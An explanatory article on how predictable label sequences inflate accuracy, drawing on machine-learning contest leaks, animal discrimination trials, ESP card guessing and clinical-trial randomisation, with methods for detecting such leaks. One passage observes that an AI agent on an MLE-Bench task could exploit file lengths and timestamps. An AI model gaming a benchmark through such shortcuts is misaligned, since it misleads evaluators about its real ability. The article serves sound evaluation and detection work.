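# How predictable test sequences inflate a classifier's measured accuracy, and how to detect it

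## How the order of a test can give the answers away

A classifier sorts items into a fixed set of categories, such as X-rays into "benign" or "malignant", or sound clips into "whale" or "no whale". An item's true category is its label. Developers usually build a classifier by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a program until its answers fit the labels of many example items, called the training set. They then run the program on a test set, made up of items that were not used in training. The share of test items it classifies correctly is its accuracy.

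A classifier's accuracy should be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from a predictor that uses only the frequency of each label. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from the inspection company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz for certifying machine-learning products, give the example of an illness that affects 100 people out of 10,000. A program that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time but finds nobody who is ill. The chance level is 99% in this example and 50% for two labels that occur equally often.

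A classifier can score far above chance without having learned its task if the correct labels follow a predictable order. For example, if a test's labels alternate between 0 and 1, half are 0 and half are 1, so chance accuracy is 50%. But anyone who has noticed the pattern and knows one label can fill in all the others without looking at an item. A rule that gives the right answers on a particular test without performing the intended task is called a shortcut. Researchers call it leakage when the shortcut relies on information that the model gets only during evaluation and would not have in real use. Animals and people can also learn the order of a test instead of its content.

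The usual reading of a test score assumes that the items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that one unchanging process produces every item and no item depends on any other, which rules out predictable orders. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this assumption every correlation in the training data recurs in the test data, so a test score indicates performance on future items. This applies to accidental correlations as well as useful ones. If somebody compiled the files in a patterned order, and the training and test sets share the pattern, the score includes whatever the classifier gained from it.

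Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, give a formal definition of the dependence in question. A series X₁, X₂, … has temporal dependence when, for at least two different times t and τ,

P(Xₜ | X_τ) ≠ P(Xₜ),

that is, when knowing one member of the series changes the odds for another. In the alternating test the probability that a given label is 1 is one half, but once the previous label is known to be 0, the probability is 1. A coin that someone flips again and again has no such dependence. Nor does a series whose members arrive in random order, because shuffling destroys the link between neighbours.

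### Four ways for the order to reach a classifier

Predictable labels do no harm until the order gets through to whatever is giving the answers. It can get through in four ways.

The order of a test gives answers away most directly when the classifier is shown the earlier correct labels. Many tests do this on purpose, by revealing the right answer after each attempt. Read and Žliobaitė observe that in a stream of data the true label must arrive at least one step after the prediction, or there would be nothing to predict. Even with a one-step delay, if a test alternates between two labels, a classifier can get every item after the first right by giving the opposite of the last label. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the application. If the true labels would also arrive promptly in real use, a rule that relies on them is a legitimate competitor, though its accuracy still doesn't measure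 skill at judging the items.

An item may also carry its position or time in a file name, a timestamp, a row number or a slow drift of the sensor that recorded it. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest run with SETI Breakthrough Listen, a search for radio signals from other civilisations, in which the organisers processed the recordings one class at a time and did not reset the files' timestamps. Competitors could easily predict the class from those timestamps. In another contest, on advertising fraud, the organisers mistakenly sorted events with the same timestamp so that positive labels came after negative ones.

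A clearer case came up in June 2026 in a contest on identifying fish ponds, set by the UN's food and telecommunications agencies on the platform Zindi. BigZ (2026), in *Critical Data Leakage*, a post on the contest's forum, pointed out that the training file held 570 rows with label 0 followed by 393 rows with label 1. The test labels were secret, but BigZ inferred their order by comparing each feature's correlation with the label in the training file to its correlation with the row number in the test file. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.911 with each other, as they would if the test rows also ran from label 0 to label 1. A participant who answered 0 for the first 515 rows and 1 for the rest got a perfect score without using a model. Five days later another post, *High Alert* (2026), reported that about 19 people had the perfect score.

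A model can also exploit the order of a test if it retains information from one item to the next. Chat systems do this by design. Sculley and colleagues note that a language model's earlier responses become part of the context for its later ones. Memory can help even if nobody reveals the correct labels during the test. Suppose that the labels alternate between two classes, that a model has learned this in training, and that it can recognise only one item in ten and has to guess the rest. Without memory, its expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. With memory, it guesses only until the first item it recognises, which comes after nine others on average, and can then get every later label right by alternating. On a test of 200 items, it would on average get four or five wrong at the start and finish near 98%.

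Finally, order can give the answers away when training and test items come from the same stretch of time or the same stretch of a list. If developers cut one long recording into pieces and split them randomly between the two sets, almost every test piece has close neighbours in the training set. If neighbours share a label, the classifier need only work out where a piece belongs and copy the label it learned for that stretch. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found this problem in the Chinese Mammography Database, a public collection of breast X-rays. Using the 1,107 breasts in one part of the collection (563 malignant and 544 benign), they trained a classifier on only the serial number in the patient's identifier. It reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9926 on the test set. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen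 malignant case above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would score 0.5.

This happens because the list has long runs of the same diagnosis. When Toufah and colleagues divided it into ten equal parts, three consecutive parts contained no malignant cases and another contained only malignant cases. Someone who knew only which tenth of the list a patient was in, and guessed the more common diagnosis in that tenth, would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. The classifier could do even better because a random split had scattered the test patients among the training patients. The same test on a second mammography collection, CBIS-DDSM, gave an AUC of 0.54, which is close to guessing, so the leak came from how the first list was compiled and not from the mammograms. The leak had also affected a separate benchmark by Toufah and colleagues, who withdrew the part that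 used the first list's data.

### The whale-call contest

The best-known contest of this sort is Right Whale Redux, a Kaggle contest sponsored in 2013 by a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Entrants were given short underwater sound clips, some of which contained the up-call of the North Atlantic right whale. The recordings came from four days in March 2009, and human analysts had marked the calls. In *DCL System Using Deep Learning Approaches*, Dugan, Clark and colleagues (2016), from the Cornell group that supplied the data, report that there were more than 240 entries and that the top ones were neural networks and hand-designed algorithms that compared the sound with templates.

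According to Winter and colleagues, who cite the contest's discussion forum, one team reached almost 100% accuracy by training a model on only the length of each audio file, its timestamp and the chronological order of the files. They do not explain why those properties worked so well, so these explanations are guesses. Whales may call in bouts, in which case clips recorded close together would tend to share a label. File length could indicate the label if the organisers cut clips with and without calls by different procedures.

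The report from Cornell contains a further reason to distrust such a score. Two groups of experts had gone through the same four days independently, and they disagreed a good deal: for 29 March one group counted 2,280 calls and the other 1,611. A program that judged the sound alone would have trouble matching one group's labels almost perfectly. A program that read the files could do it, because whoever cut the clips worked from those labels. (The comparison is of daily totals over continuous recordings, so it gives no exact ceiling for accuracy on clips.)

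Researchers still use the contest. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of AI agents that run machine-learning experiments on their own, includes it among ten tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark assembled from past Kaggle contests. The task has 22,692 training clips and 25,149 test clips. An agent with unrestricted access to the files can try using lengths and timestamps as easily as a human team can, so its score on this task is meaningful only if whoever prepared the files removed those traces.

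### Where order cannot help

A model that sees one item at a time, with no trace of position in the item and no memory of the items before it, cannot exploit the order of the test. Such a model is a fixed function f, which returns the same answer f(x) for an item x whatever came earlier. On n test items with labels y₁ to yₙ its accuracy is

(1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answer matches the label and as 0 if it does not. Rearranging the test only rearranges the terms of the sum, and the total stays the same. The labels may alternate, run in blocks or follow a shuffle, and this model will score exactly what it scored before.

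If shuffling the test changes a classifier's score by more than random variation would, the classifier was using the order. An unchanged score does not rule out clues to the original position in the items themselves, because a clue such as a file's timestamp stays with the file and can still be read after the shuffle.

It is harder than it looks to establish that an item carries no trace of its position in the test. Toufah and colleagues point out that a patient's serial number is not part of the X-ray, so a model given only the pixels cannot read it directly. They also say they did not check whether some property of the images changes along the list, for instance with the period in which the hospital took them. A microphone that warms up over an hour, or a lamp that dims, can affect every recording, and a classifier without memory can then tell early items from late ones by their content.

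### A test set taken at regular intervals

The order of the data can also distort a test before it begins, if developers use that order to choose the test items. They sometimes put every fourth or every tenth item in the test set, since this needs no random numbers and gives the same split each time. If the labels alternate, the result is badly wrong.

If the labels in a data set alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and every fourth item goes into the test set, the test set contains items 4, 8, 12 and so on, which all have label 1. A program that always answers 1 therefore scores 100%. The remaining items form the training set, where the labels repeat in the pattern 0, 1, 0, so label 0 is more common. A program that has learned nothing and falls back on the more common training label scores 0%. The same happens with any even interval, whereas an odd interval gives a test set with alternating labels.

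| Interval | Test items (label 0 / label 1) | Training items (label 0 / label 1) | Score of always answering 1 | Score of the commoner training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every 2nd | 0 / 500 | 500 / 0 | 100% | 0% |
| every 4th | 0 / 250 | 500 / 250 | 100% | 0% |
| every 5th | 100 / 100 | 400 / 400 | 50% | tie |
| every 10th | 0 / 100 | 500 / 400 | 100% | 0% |

The data set as a whole is perfectly balanced, so a developer who checked only the overall counts would take 50% as the chance level. On the test set with every fourth item, a classifier that scored 90% would look excellent, even though a rule that always answers 1 would score higher. A classifier that had learned a little, but tended to choose the more common training label when unsure, could score far below 50% and look broken.

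Cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different quarter of the data held out each time, does not fix the problem. Each quarter contains only one label, and the other label is always more common in the three quarters used for training. A program that has learned nothing and just guesses the more common training label therefore scores 0% all four times.

This is consistent with the argument about models without memory, because the order in which such a model sees the test items still makes no difference. The alternation affected the result earlier, when the data were split, by leaving only one right answer in the test set.

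### What the previous label is worth

Perfect alternation is rare, so a more useful case is a sequence of two labels in which each label repeats the previous one with probability r, regardless of anything earlier. The labels alternate strictly when r = 0, behave like a series of coin flips when r = 0.5, and come in long runs when r is close to 1. The average run length is 1/(1 − r).

How well can a rule do that sees only the earlier labels? At every step it has two options. It can give the previous label again, which is right with probability r, or it can give the opposite label, which is right with probability 1 − r. Older labels cannot improve on this, since by assumption they have no further bearing on the next one. If the rule repeats the previous label on a share q of the items, its expected accuracy is

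q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r).

This expression is linear in q, so it is highest at q = 1 if r is above one half and at q = 0 if r is below. The best rule that uses only the label history therefore scores max(r, 1 − r). This rule is the repeat-last predictor when labels tend to persist and the alternation predictor when they tend to switch.

None of this shows up in the label counts. For any r strictly between 0 and 1, both labels occur equally often in the long run, and the chance level stays at 50%. (Forcing the counts to be exactly equal does not help either, because a predictor that keeps a tally then knows which label is still owed.)

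Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), in *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, trained rats to listen to a mixture of a high and a low tone and go left or right according to which was louder. A correct choice earned water, and a wrong one brought a light and a five-second wait. The experimenters made the correct category repeat with probability 0.7 in some blocks of 200 trials and 0.2 in others, while keeping both categories equally frequent overall. A predictor with no access to the tones could score 70% in the repeating blocks by giving the last correct answer again, and 80% in the alternating blocks by giving the opposite one.

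The formula max(r, 1 − r) can underestimate how well past labels predict the next one if r changes during the test. With equal numbers of both kinds of block, the category repeats on 45% of all trials, so the formula gives only 55% for the pooled sequence, but a predictor given the block type averages 75%. The formula can also give too low a figure when patterns are longer than one step. In the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the previous label repeats half the time, so the formula gives 50%, yet predicting the opposite of the label two places back is always right. For such sequences, max(r, 1 − r) is a lower bound on the accuracy achievable from past labels, and the actual figure may be much higher.

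The ten rats in the main group, which completed about 56,000 trials each on average, learned the sequence. Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues found that they tended to repeat their last choice in the repeating blocks and to switch in the alternating blocks. This tendency grew over five to ten consecutive correct repetitions or alternations and almost disappeared after a single error. The rats were right on 76% of trials after a correct choice and 72% after an error, which gives a rough measure of how much the tendency helped them. The comparison is imperfect because a rat that has just made an error may also be less attentive, but the 4-point gap is far smaller than the 20 or 30 points that a predictor could gain from the sequence alone, without hearing the sounds.

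When the sequence followed the block's usual pattern, it raised the rats' accuracy most on trials where the two tones were hard to tell apart, and hardly at all where the difference was plain. On some trials the mixture contained no net evidence for either side, but the rewarded side still followed the sequence, so a rat could be right well over half the time. The sequence therefore helped most with the faintest differences, which experimenters need to measure how well an animal hears.

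## Animals that alternate: choosing trial orders for discrimination tests

Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues built a pattern into their trials to see whether rats would follow it. Most people who test animals want an order that gives the animal no help, so that it can earn rewards only by telling the stimuli apart. They usually use a two-choice discrimination task. For example, an experimenter places a striped card and a plain card side by side and always puts the food behind the striped one. The striped card is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the label sequence is the list of correct sides.

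An animal that has not yet learned what the stripes mean seldom chooses at random. It may always go left, or switch sides on every trial. It may also return to the side where it was just rewarded (a "win-stay" habit) or avoid that side ("win-shift"). Holleman, Mąka and colleagues (2019) suggest in *An incremental training method with automated, extendable maze* that rodents alternate because a foraging animal gains nothing by returning to a place it has just emptied. Alternation was also the main habit in preliminary experiments for *Short-term auditory priming in freely-moving mice* (2023).

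Mice and people stick to one side more when the task is harder. In *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans*, Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro (2020) had mice swim towards a striped pattern to find a platform they could rest on. Raising the pattern's contrast from 0 to 100% cut the mice's tendency to keep choosing one side by about 74%, but alternation stayed much the same at every contrast. People pushing a joystick also favoured one side when two images looked alike. Both species stuck to one side or alternated more when the experimenters rewarded them for doing so.

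### Why a habit can pass for learning

If the order is random, an animal that follows a habit such as alternating is right half the time on average, but its score on a short test can be far from 50%. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, cite animal studies with as few as 10 trials per session. They also note that experimenters often count a task as learned once the animal makes 70% correct choices in a set number of consecutive sessions.

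If an experimenter tosses a coin to choose the correct side on each of ten trials, an animal that starts on the left and then switches every time has a 17% chance (176/1,024) of getting at least seven right. The chance of getting at least 70% right falls to about 6% with 20 trials and 0.3% with 50.

In a single session, an animal that guessed would have the same chances as one that alternated. But if the experimenter reuses the trial order, a guesser that got seven right on Monday starts afresh on Tuesday, whereas an animal that rigidly alternates gets the same seven right every day, as does every other animal in the group with the same habit. Requiring several good sessions in a row is meant to rule out luck, but it can't do that when an alternating animal gets the same order each time.

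### Gellermann's series

Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, credit the classic statement of this problem to Gellermann's *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments* (1933). Gellermann argued that ordinary random orders let incorrect habits, such as alternating between locations, reach an accuracy of up to 70%, and proposed using only orders that pass five criteria. The table lists these criteria for ten trials, with A and B for the two sides and examples from Jadoul and colleagues.

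| Criterion | What it blocks | A series it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Five As and five Bs | Scoring above 50% by always choosing one side | ABBAABABAA |
| No more than three alike in a row | A long streak of reward on one side, which could teach a side habit | BAAAABBBAB |
| At least two As and two Bs in each half | One side paying off for most of a half-session | AAABABBBAB |
| Five changes of side | Cues from the act of swapping the stimuli | ABABBBAABA |
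| About 50% correct for single alternation (ABAB…) and double alternation (AABB…) | Scoring above 50% by alternating | ABBBABAAAB |

The fourth criterion addresses a possible cue from handling. The experimenter swaps the two stimuli between some trials and leaves them in place between others, and an animal might notice the difference. Gellermann reasoned that with five changes in ten trials, the stimuli would change places about half the time, so the cue would favour neither response. The last example in the table is a random order on which an animal that began with A and alternated would get 80%.

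Gellermann found that 44 of the 1,024 possible orders of ten trials met all five criteria, and experimenters copied from those 44 for decades. PyGellermann is a free program that makes new series of any length. It shuffles a balanced sequence until the result passes a slightly relaxed version of the criteria. It accepts any series with at most half as many changes as trials, and the user decides how far from 50% an alternating animal may score. Generating a series of 100 trials takes 30 to 60 seconds, and much longer ones are impractical. Jadoul and colleagues also consider longer series less necessary, since a long random sequence usually comes close to meeting most of the criteria.

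They describe two ways that purely random orders can cause harm. During a test, the order may happen to match an animal's habit and inflate its score. During training, such a match rewards the habit, so the animal may keep alternating instead of learning about the stimuli. They also report that their series give decent protection against win-stay and win-shift, two habits that the original criteria do not mention.

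### What a limit on runs gives away

Jadoul and colleagues acknowledge that every added constraint makes a sequence more predictable. In one of their accepted series, AAABBABABB, an observer who knows the criteria and learns the correct side after each trial could predict three trials without ever seeing the stimuli. After AAA, the limit of three in a row makes B certain on trial 4. All five As have appeared by trial 8, so the equal count makes B certain on trials 9 and 10. If the observer guesses on the other seven trials, the expected score is 6.5 out of 10. The run limit alone adds half a point.

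Limiting how many trials in a row can have the same correct side gives an advantage to the alternation predictor, which always answers with the opposite of the previous correct side. This advantage does not shrink as the test grows. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each trial and overrides it only when the limit requires a switch. With a limit of three, a run lasts one trial with probability 1/2, two trials with probability 1/4 and three trials with probability 1/4, so the average run is 1.75 trials long. Each run begins with a change of side, so the side changes on 1/1.75, or 57%, of trials. The alternation predictor therefore scores 57% without knowing the rule.

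| Longest run allowed | Trials whose answer is certain | Score of the alternation predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 57% |
| 4 | 7% | 53% |
| no limit | 0% | 50% |

The scores are higher if the experimenter draws whole sequences and discards those that break the rule, because sequences with many short runs are more likely to be kept. For long sequences, the alternation predictor then scores about 62% when runs are limited to three trials and 72% when they are limited to two.

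*Superior continuous quantity discrimination in a freshwater turtle* (2021) uses the stricter limit, with the larger quantity never appearing on the same side more than twice in a row, to control for side bias. This removes most of what an animal could gain by sticking to one side, but after two trials on the same side the next must be on the other, and the alternation predictor scores close to the usual 70% criterion for learning. The limit of three is still common. In *Open-Source Platform for Adjustable Training Regimes in Freely Moving and Head-Fixed Mice* (2026), for example, the same pattern never appeared on more than three trials in a row.

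Gellermann's fifth criterion closes this gap only for an animal that switches sides on every trial, regardless of the outcome. An animal that goes to the opposite of the last correct side instead repeats its own choice after an error. Each of the 44 series has exactly five changes of side in ten trials, so this animal is right on five of the nine trials after the first. Over 100 sessions, that makes 500 right out of 900, a total that guessing would reach about once in 2,000 attempts. A researcher who pooled the sessions and compared the result with 50% would conclude that the animal had learned something about the stimuli.

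A predictor that knew all 44 series could do far better. If each series is equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 44 ≈ 5.46 bits, compared with 10 bits for ten coin tosses. The probability that the best guess on a trial is wrong is at most half the uncertainty about that trial in bits. The expected number of errors in ten trials is therefore at most 2.73. The predictor's expected score would be at least 72% without looking at the cards, which is above the 70% that the list was meant to stop alternating animals from reaching.

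### Who could use it

To exploit a run limit, a predictor has to find out the correct side after each trial, remember the last few, and have enough experience to learn the pattern. Rewards reveal the correct side, and the rats of Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues had tens of thousands of trials to learn from. An animal that sees a few dozen trials is much less likely to learn the limit. But if it already tends to switch sides after a reward, the limit raises its score from the first day without any learning. To exploit the limit, a computer model would need to see the earlier correct answers or remember items it had recognised.

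People can also exploit answers that alternate too often. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) examined the answer keys of ten published SATs, the American college-entrance exam. The correct answer was never in the same position more than three times in a row, although random keys would have contained about seven longer runs. In questions with five options, it repeated the previous position 16% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Someone guessing could therefore be right about 21% of the time by avoiding the position of the previous answer. Bar-Hillel and Attali call the advantage from such strategies slight, and they found that guessers could gain more by exploiting the even spread of answers over positions. They advised examiners to randomise and accept occasional long runs, since no guessing strategy can beat a random key even if everybody knows how it was made. Israel's national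 testing institute dropped its balancing rules in 1999 as a result of their work.

Random ordering suits exams better than ten-trial sessions with rats. A random order can't be learned in advance, but it can happen to match a habit. Rats in the same cage may well share a habit, which exam candidates have little reason to do.

### A simulated animal

Whether Gellermann's rule makes animals less one-sided is a separate question, and Herrera and Treviño tested it by simulation. They tested no animals in that study. Their simulated chooser ignored the stimuli altogether and chose a side according to past rewards:

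P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_R − V_L + B)))

V_R and V_L are the current values of the two sides. A side's value jumps to 1 when the chooser is rewarded for picking it and decays by a fixed fraction on every other trial. β sets how strictly the chooser follows the values, and B is an inborn preference for one side. They ran the model on sets of 100 trial orders, each 100 trials long, some fully random and some with the rule that no side could be correct more than three times in a row.

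The rule removed long one-sided stretches from the trial orders, but for every β of 3 or more, the chooser produced more one-sided stretches of its own with the rule than without it. The gap was wider for longer stretches. It persisted when the values decayed at different rates, and it shrank but did not reverse when the chooser had an inborn preference of 5 or 10%. Published data from rats, monkeys and people gave β values between about 8 and 14, well inside the affected range. With fully random orders, the chooser was rewarded on about 50% of trials. The rule lowered that rate by about 2 to 3% under many of the settings, and the drop shrank as β or the inborn preference increased.

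Herrera and Treviño explain that a fully random order sometimes puts the reward on the neglected side many times in a row, which breaks the habit. A limit of three prevents such long runs. It also makes the correct side change on more than half the trials, so an animal that returns to the side just rewarded will tend to lose, while one that alternates has an advantage. This is consistent with the lower reward rate.

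Herrera and Treviño say that the size of the effect depends on the chooser's equations. A drop of 2 or 3% would be hard to detect in a small group of animals. They suggest training with a limit on runs, then switching to fully random orders once the animal's choices have settled. That would at least keep the alternation predictor at 50% during the trials used to measure accuracy.

### Testing an order before using it

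Holleman and colleagues trained four rats to go left or right according to a tone. They excluded trial orders with more than three repeats or with frequent switches, generated thousands of the remaining ones, and simulated four habits on them: always choosing one side, alternating, win-stay and win-shift. They accepted their generator only when no habit scored above 60% on average at any session length they used. The rats alternated so persistently that the best mix for training was 60% repeats and 40% switches.

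That mix has a drawback, since the repeat-last predictor scores 60% on it without hearing a tone. By this standard, the rats' average of 59% in the first phase of training is no evidence of learning. In the last phase they reached 87%, and none of the simulated habits came close to that.

Some laboratories now adjust the trial order while the animal works. In *Short-term auditory priming in freely-moving mice*, a program estimated which habit the mouse was following and chose trials on which that habit would fail. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026), the chance that the target appeared in a given position fell in proportion to how often the mouse had gone there. If a mouse had always run left, the next target was equally likely to be in the centre or on the right. This keeps a mouse from scoring well by sticking to one side. But because the order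 depends on the animal's past choices, a mouse that always went where it had gone least would do better than chance until its choices evened out.

An order meant to be fully random also needs checking, because the software may not produce one. In *Proactive and reactive inhibitory control in rats* (2014), rats had to respond on "go" trials and hold back on "stop" trials. The paper compared its trials with simulated random sequences and found that the randomising function in the laboratory software made neighbouring trials slightly too similar, so a stop trial was a little more likely after another stop trial. A rat that had noticed this should have become more cautious after stop trials and held back successfully more often. The rats did slow down, but they held back successfully less often, so the paper concluded that the flaw had contributed very little to the results.

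## Guessing cards and treatments: what a balanced sequence reveals

Most trial orders in animal experiments have the same number of correct answers on each side, and many test sets for classifiers have the same number of items in each class. This balance keeps the chance level at 50%. It seems to put no other limit on the order, because a thorough shuffle makes every arrangement with those counts equally likely.

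The shuffled sequence is still partly predictable for anyone who knows the counts and learns the answers one by one. Suppose a test has four trials, two with answer A and two with answer B. If the first answer is A, one A and two Bs remain, so the second answer is B with probability 2/3. Once the first three answers are known, the fourth is certain. Statisticians have calculated how much this improves guessing in telepathy experiments and clinical trials.

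### Rhine's telepathy deck

J. B. Rhine, who ran a parapsychology laboratory in Durham, North Carolina, tested people for extrasensory perception (ESP) with a deck of 25 cards, five for each of five symbols: a circle, a plus sign, wavy lines, a square and a star. A sender looked at the cards in turn, and a guesser tried to name each one. ESP researchers often told guessers how they were doing after every card. According to Diaconis's *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (1978), they hoped that rewarding correct guesses this way would help people learn to use ESP.

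In *The Analysis of Sequential Experiments with Feedback to Subjects*, Diaconis and Graham (1981) calculated how many hits a guesser without ESP can expect.

| What the guesser learns after each card | Expected hits out of 25 with the best strategy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Whether the guess was right | 6.65 |
| Which card it was | 8.65 |

(The figure of 6.65 comes from a later paper, Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020), in *Guessing about Guessing*; the 1981 paper printed 6.63.)

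Without feedback, every strategy has the same expected score. Each position in a shuffled deck is equally likely to hold any of the five symbols, so any guess has a 1/5 chance of being right. The strategy changes only the spread of scores. A guesser who says "star" 25 times gets exactly five hits, while one who names each symbol five times can score well above or below five.

If the guesser sees each card after guessing, the best strategy is to name the symbol with the most cards left, choosing freely when there is a tie. The experimenter shows the card whatever the guess was, so a worse guess now would not give the guesser better information later. The chance of a hit is the number of cards left with that symbol divided by the total number of cards left.

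This advantage builds slowly. The first guess is right 20% of the time, and if the first card is a star, each of the other symbols has a probability of 5/24, or 20.8%, on the second. The guesser is right 49% of the time with three cards left, 58% with two left, and always on the last card. The guesser therefore averages about 2.08 hits on the last three cards, instead of 0.6 without seeing the earlier cards. That difference is 40% of the whole gain from seeing the cards.

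A guesser who is told only "right" or "wrong" can't keep an exact count of the remaining cards, because a wrong guess doesn't reveal which card was drawn. Each guess also affects what the guesser learns, so the most likely symbol is not always the best guess. Diaconis and Graham demonstrated this with a deck of nine cards. For Rhine's deck, finding the best possible score took 15 hours of computing time in the 1970s.

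People can nevertheless get close to it with pencil and paper. *Guessing about Guessing* gives a rule that starts each symbol at 5, subtracts 1 for every correct guess of that symbol and adds 0.35 for every wrong one. The guesser names the symbol with the highest total and can expect 6.61 hits. A wrong guess of "star" raises the star's total because a different card has left the deck, so stars make up a larger share of the rest.

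According to the same paper, the highest recorded ESP scores essentially never exceeded 8.65, and no long-term subject averaged more than 6.63. An average of six and a half hits is therefore no evidence of telepathy if the guesser had feedback, though these figures do not prove that anyone counted cards. Guessers could also get feedback by accident when they sat in the same room as the sender.

The advantage of seeing each card over hearing only "right" or "wrong" grows with the number of symbols. With 100 different cards, a guesser who sees each card after guessing it can expect 5.2 hits, while one who hears only "right" or "wrong" can expect 1.72. The first figure keeps rising as the deck gets larger. *Extremal Expectations in Card Guessing with Partial Feedback* (Luo, 2026) proves that, for any balanced deck, the expected score with right-or-wrong feedback is always less than e − 1 (about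 1.72) times the expected score without feedback. With only two symbols, the two kinds of feedback are equivalent, since a wrong guess of one symbol reveals the other.

### Guessing the next treatment

Medical researchers face the two-symbol version of the problem. Suppose they compare a new drug with a standard one on 100 patients. They shuffle a list of 50 assignments to each drug, and each eligible patient who arrives gets the next drug on the list. A doctor who decides who is eligible, and who can tell which drugs earlier patients received, may have a fair idea of which drug comes next. If the doctor believes in the new drug and expects it to be next, he or she may turn away a sickly patient, perhaps without meaning to. The new drug then goes to healthier patients and looks better than it is.

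Statisticians call this selection bias. David Blackwell and J. L. Hodges analysed it in 1957, measuring it by the number of assignments the doctor could guess correctly. It also arises with more than two treatments. *Card Guessing with Partial Feedback* (Diaconis, Graham and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 100 patients divided equally among four treatments. According to Diaconis and Graham's large-deck approximation, the best guesser would get about 33 assignments right in that case, compared with 25 by chance.

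For two treatments there is an exact formula. If n patients are split equally, the best guesser's expected number of correct guesses is

n/2 + 2^(n−1) / C(n, n/2) − 1/2,

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose which half of the patients get the new drug. The best strategy is again to guess the treatment with more assignments left.

Luo derives the formula by counting ties, the moments when both treatments have the same number of assignments left. To do this, Luo tracks how many assignments are left for whichever treatment has more.

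1. When there is no tie, a correct guess lowers this number by one and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged.
2. When there is a tie, the number stays the same whatever happens, because the other treatment still has as many left as before.
3. The number starts at n/2 and ends at 0, so the guesser is right exactly n/2 times outside ties, whatever the order of the list.
4. At each tie the guess is a coin toss, which adds half a correct guess on average.

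The expected score is therefore n/2 plus half the expected number of ties. The probability of a tie when 2k patients remain is C(2k, k) × C(n − 2k, n/2 − k) / C(n, n/2). Summing this over k from 1 to n/2 gives the expected number of ties, 2^n / C(n, n/2) − 1, so the expected score is n/2 + (2^n / C(n, n/2) − 1)/2.

The formula is easy to check by hand for small cases. With two patients, the only tie is at the start, so the expected score is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With four patients, there is always a tie at the start and another after two patients if those two got different treatments, which has probability 2/3. That makes 5/3 ties on average and an expected score of 2 + 5/6 ≈ 2.83. The formula gives the same values: 1 + 2/2 − 1/2 and 2 + 8/6 − 1/2.

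Kapelner and Krieger (2020), in *A Matching Procedure for Sequential Experiments*, print the formula without the final −1/2, although their figure of 55.78% for 100 patients includes it. Without that term, the figure would be 56.28%, and the formula would give an average of two correct guesses for two patients, which is impossible because the first guess is a coin toss. The sum over ties is simplest if it includes k = 0, the moment after the last patient, when both treatments have none left and are therefore tied. Subtracting 1/2 removes that tie's contribution, since there is no patient left to guess about.

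For long lists, the gain over n/2 correct guesses is close to √(πn/8) − 1/2, which is 5.8 extra correct guesses for 100 patients and 19.3 for 1,000. The gain grows more slowly than the list, so the share of correct guesses falls from 55.8% to 51.9%.

### How much balance gives away

A single list balanced only at the end can be badly unbalanced halfway through, which matters if the trial stops early. Many researchers therefore balance in small blocks. In a block of four, for example, two patients get each treatment, in random order. This keeps the groups nearly equal in size throughout the trial, but the guesser regains an advantage in every block, so the advantage no longer shrinks as the trial grows.

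Bradley Efron proposed a compromise in 1971, the biased coin. If one treatment has had fewer patients so far, the next patient gets it with probability 2/3. If the numbers are equal, a fair coin decides. In a long trial the numbers are equal about a quarter of the time, so a guesser who always names the treatment with fewer patients is right for 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 62.5% of patients.

The table compares the designs. Its last column is for the alternation predictor, which keeps no tally.

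| How the sequence is made | Best guesser who knows the design | Alternation predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 50% | 50% |
| 100 trials, 50 of each, shuffled | 55.8% | 50.5% |
| Biased coin (2/3) | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| Balanced blocks of four | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Balanced blocks of two | 75% | 75% |
| Strict alternation | 100% | 100% |

(The last row ignores the first trial, which is a coin toss unless the guesser knows where the sequence starts.) With blocks of two, the alternation predictor does as well as any guesser can, without any information about the blocks. With 100 shuffled trials it gains almost nothing, so a guesser has to count the labels so far to do better.

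Researchers who want exactly 50 patients per treatment can lower the best guess rate from 55.8% to 54.0% by tossing a fair coin for each patient until one group is full, then putting everyone else in the other group. No other way of producing an equal split has a lower rate. The drawback is that, on average, the last eight patients all get the same treatment.

Balance adds little precision in a large trial. Atkinson (2014), in *Selecting a Biased-Coin Design*, reviews nine ways of assigning treatments and finds that the ones that force balance make the next treatment easier to guess. He measures the loss from imbalance as the number of patients whose information is in effect lost. Independent coin flips give a guesser no advantage, and their loss averages one patient, so a trial of 100 patients assigned this way is on average about as precise as a balanced trial of 99.

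Some statisticians doubt that the danger is real in medicine. Kapelner and Krieger cite the view that responsible investigators would not try to guess assignments, and add that guessing is nearly impossible when many hospitals take part. Atkinson reports a similar opinion about trials in which neither doctor nor patient knows the treatment and a remote office makes the assignments. Both arguments depend on how doctors behave or what they can see, so they do little to rule out the danger for a computer model that receives every earlier answer. Training can produce something equivalent to a tally without anybody intending it.

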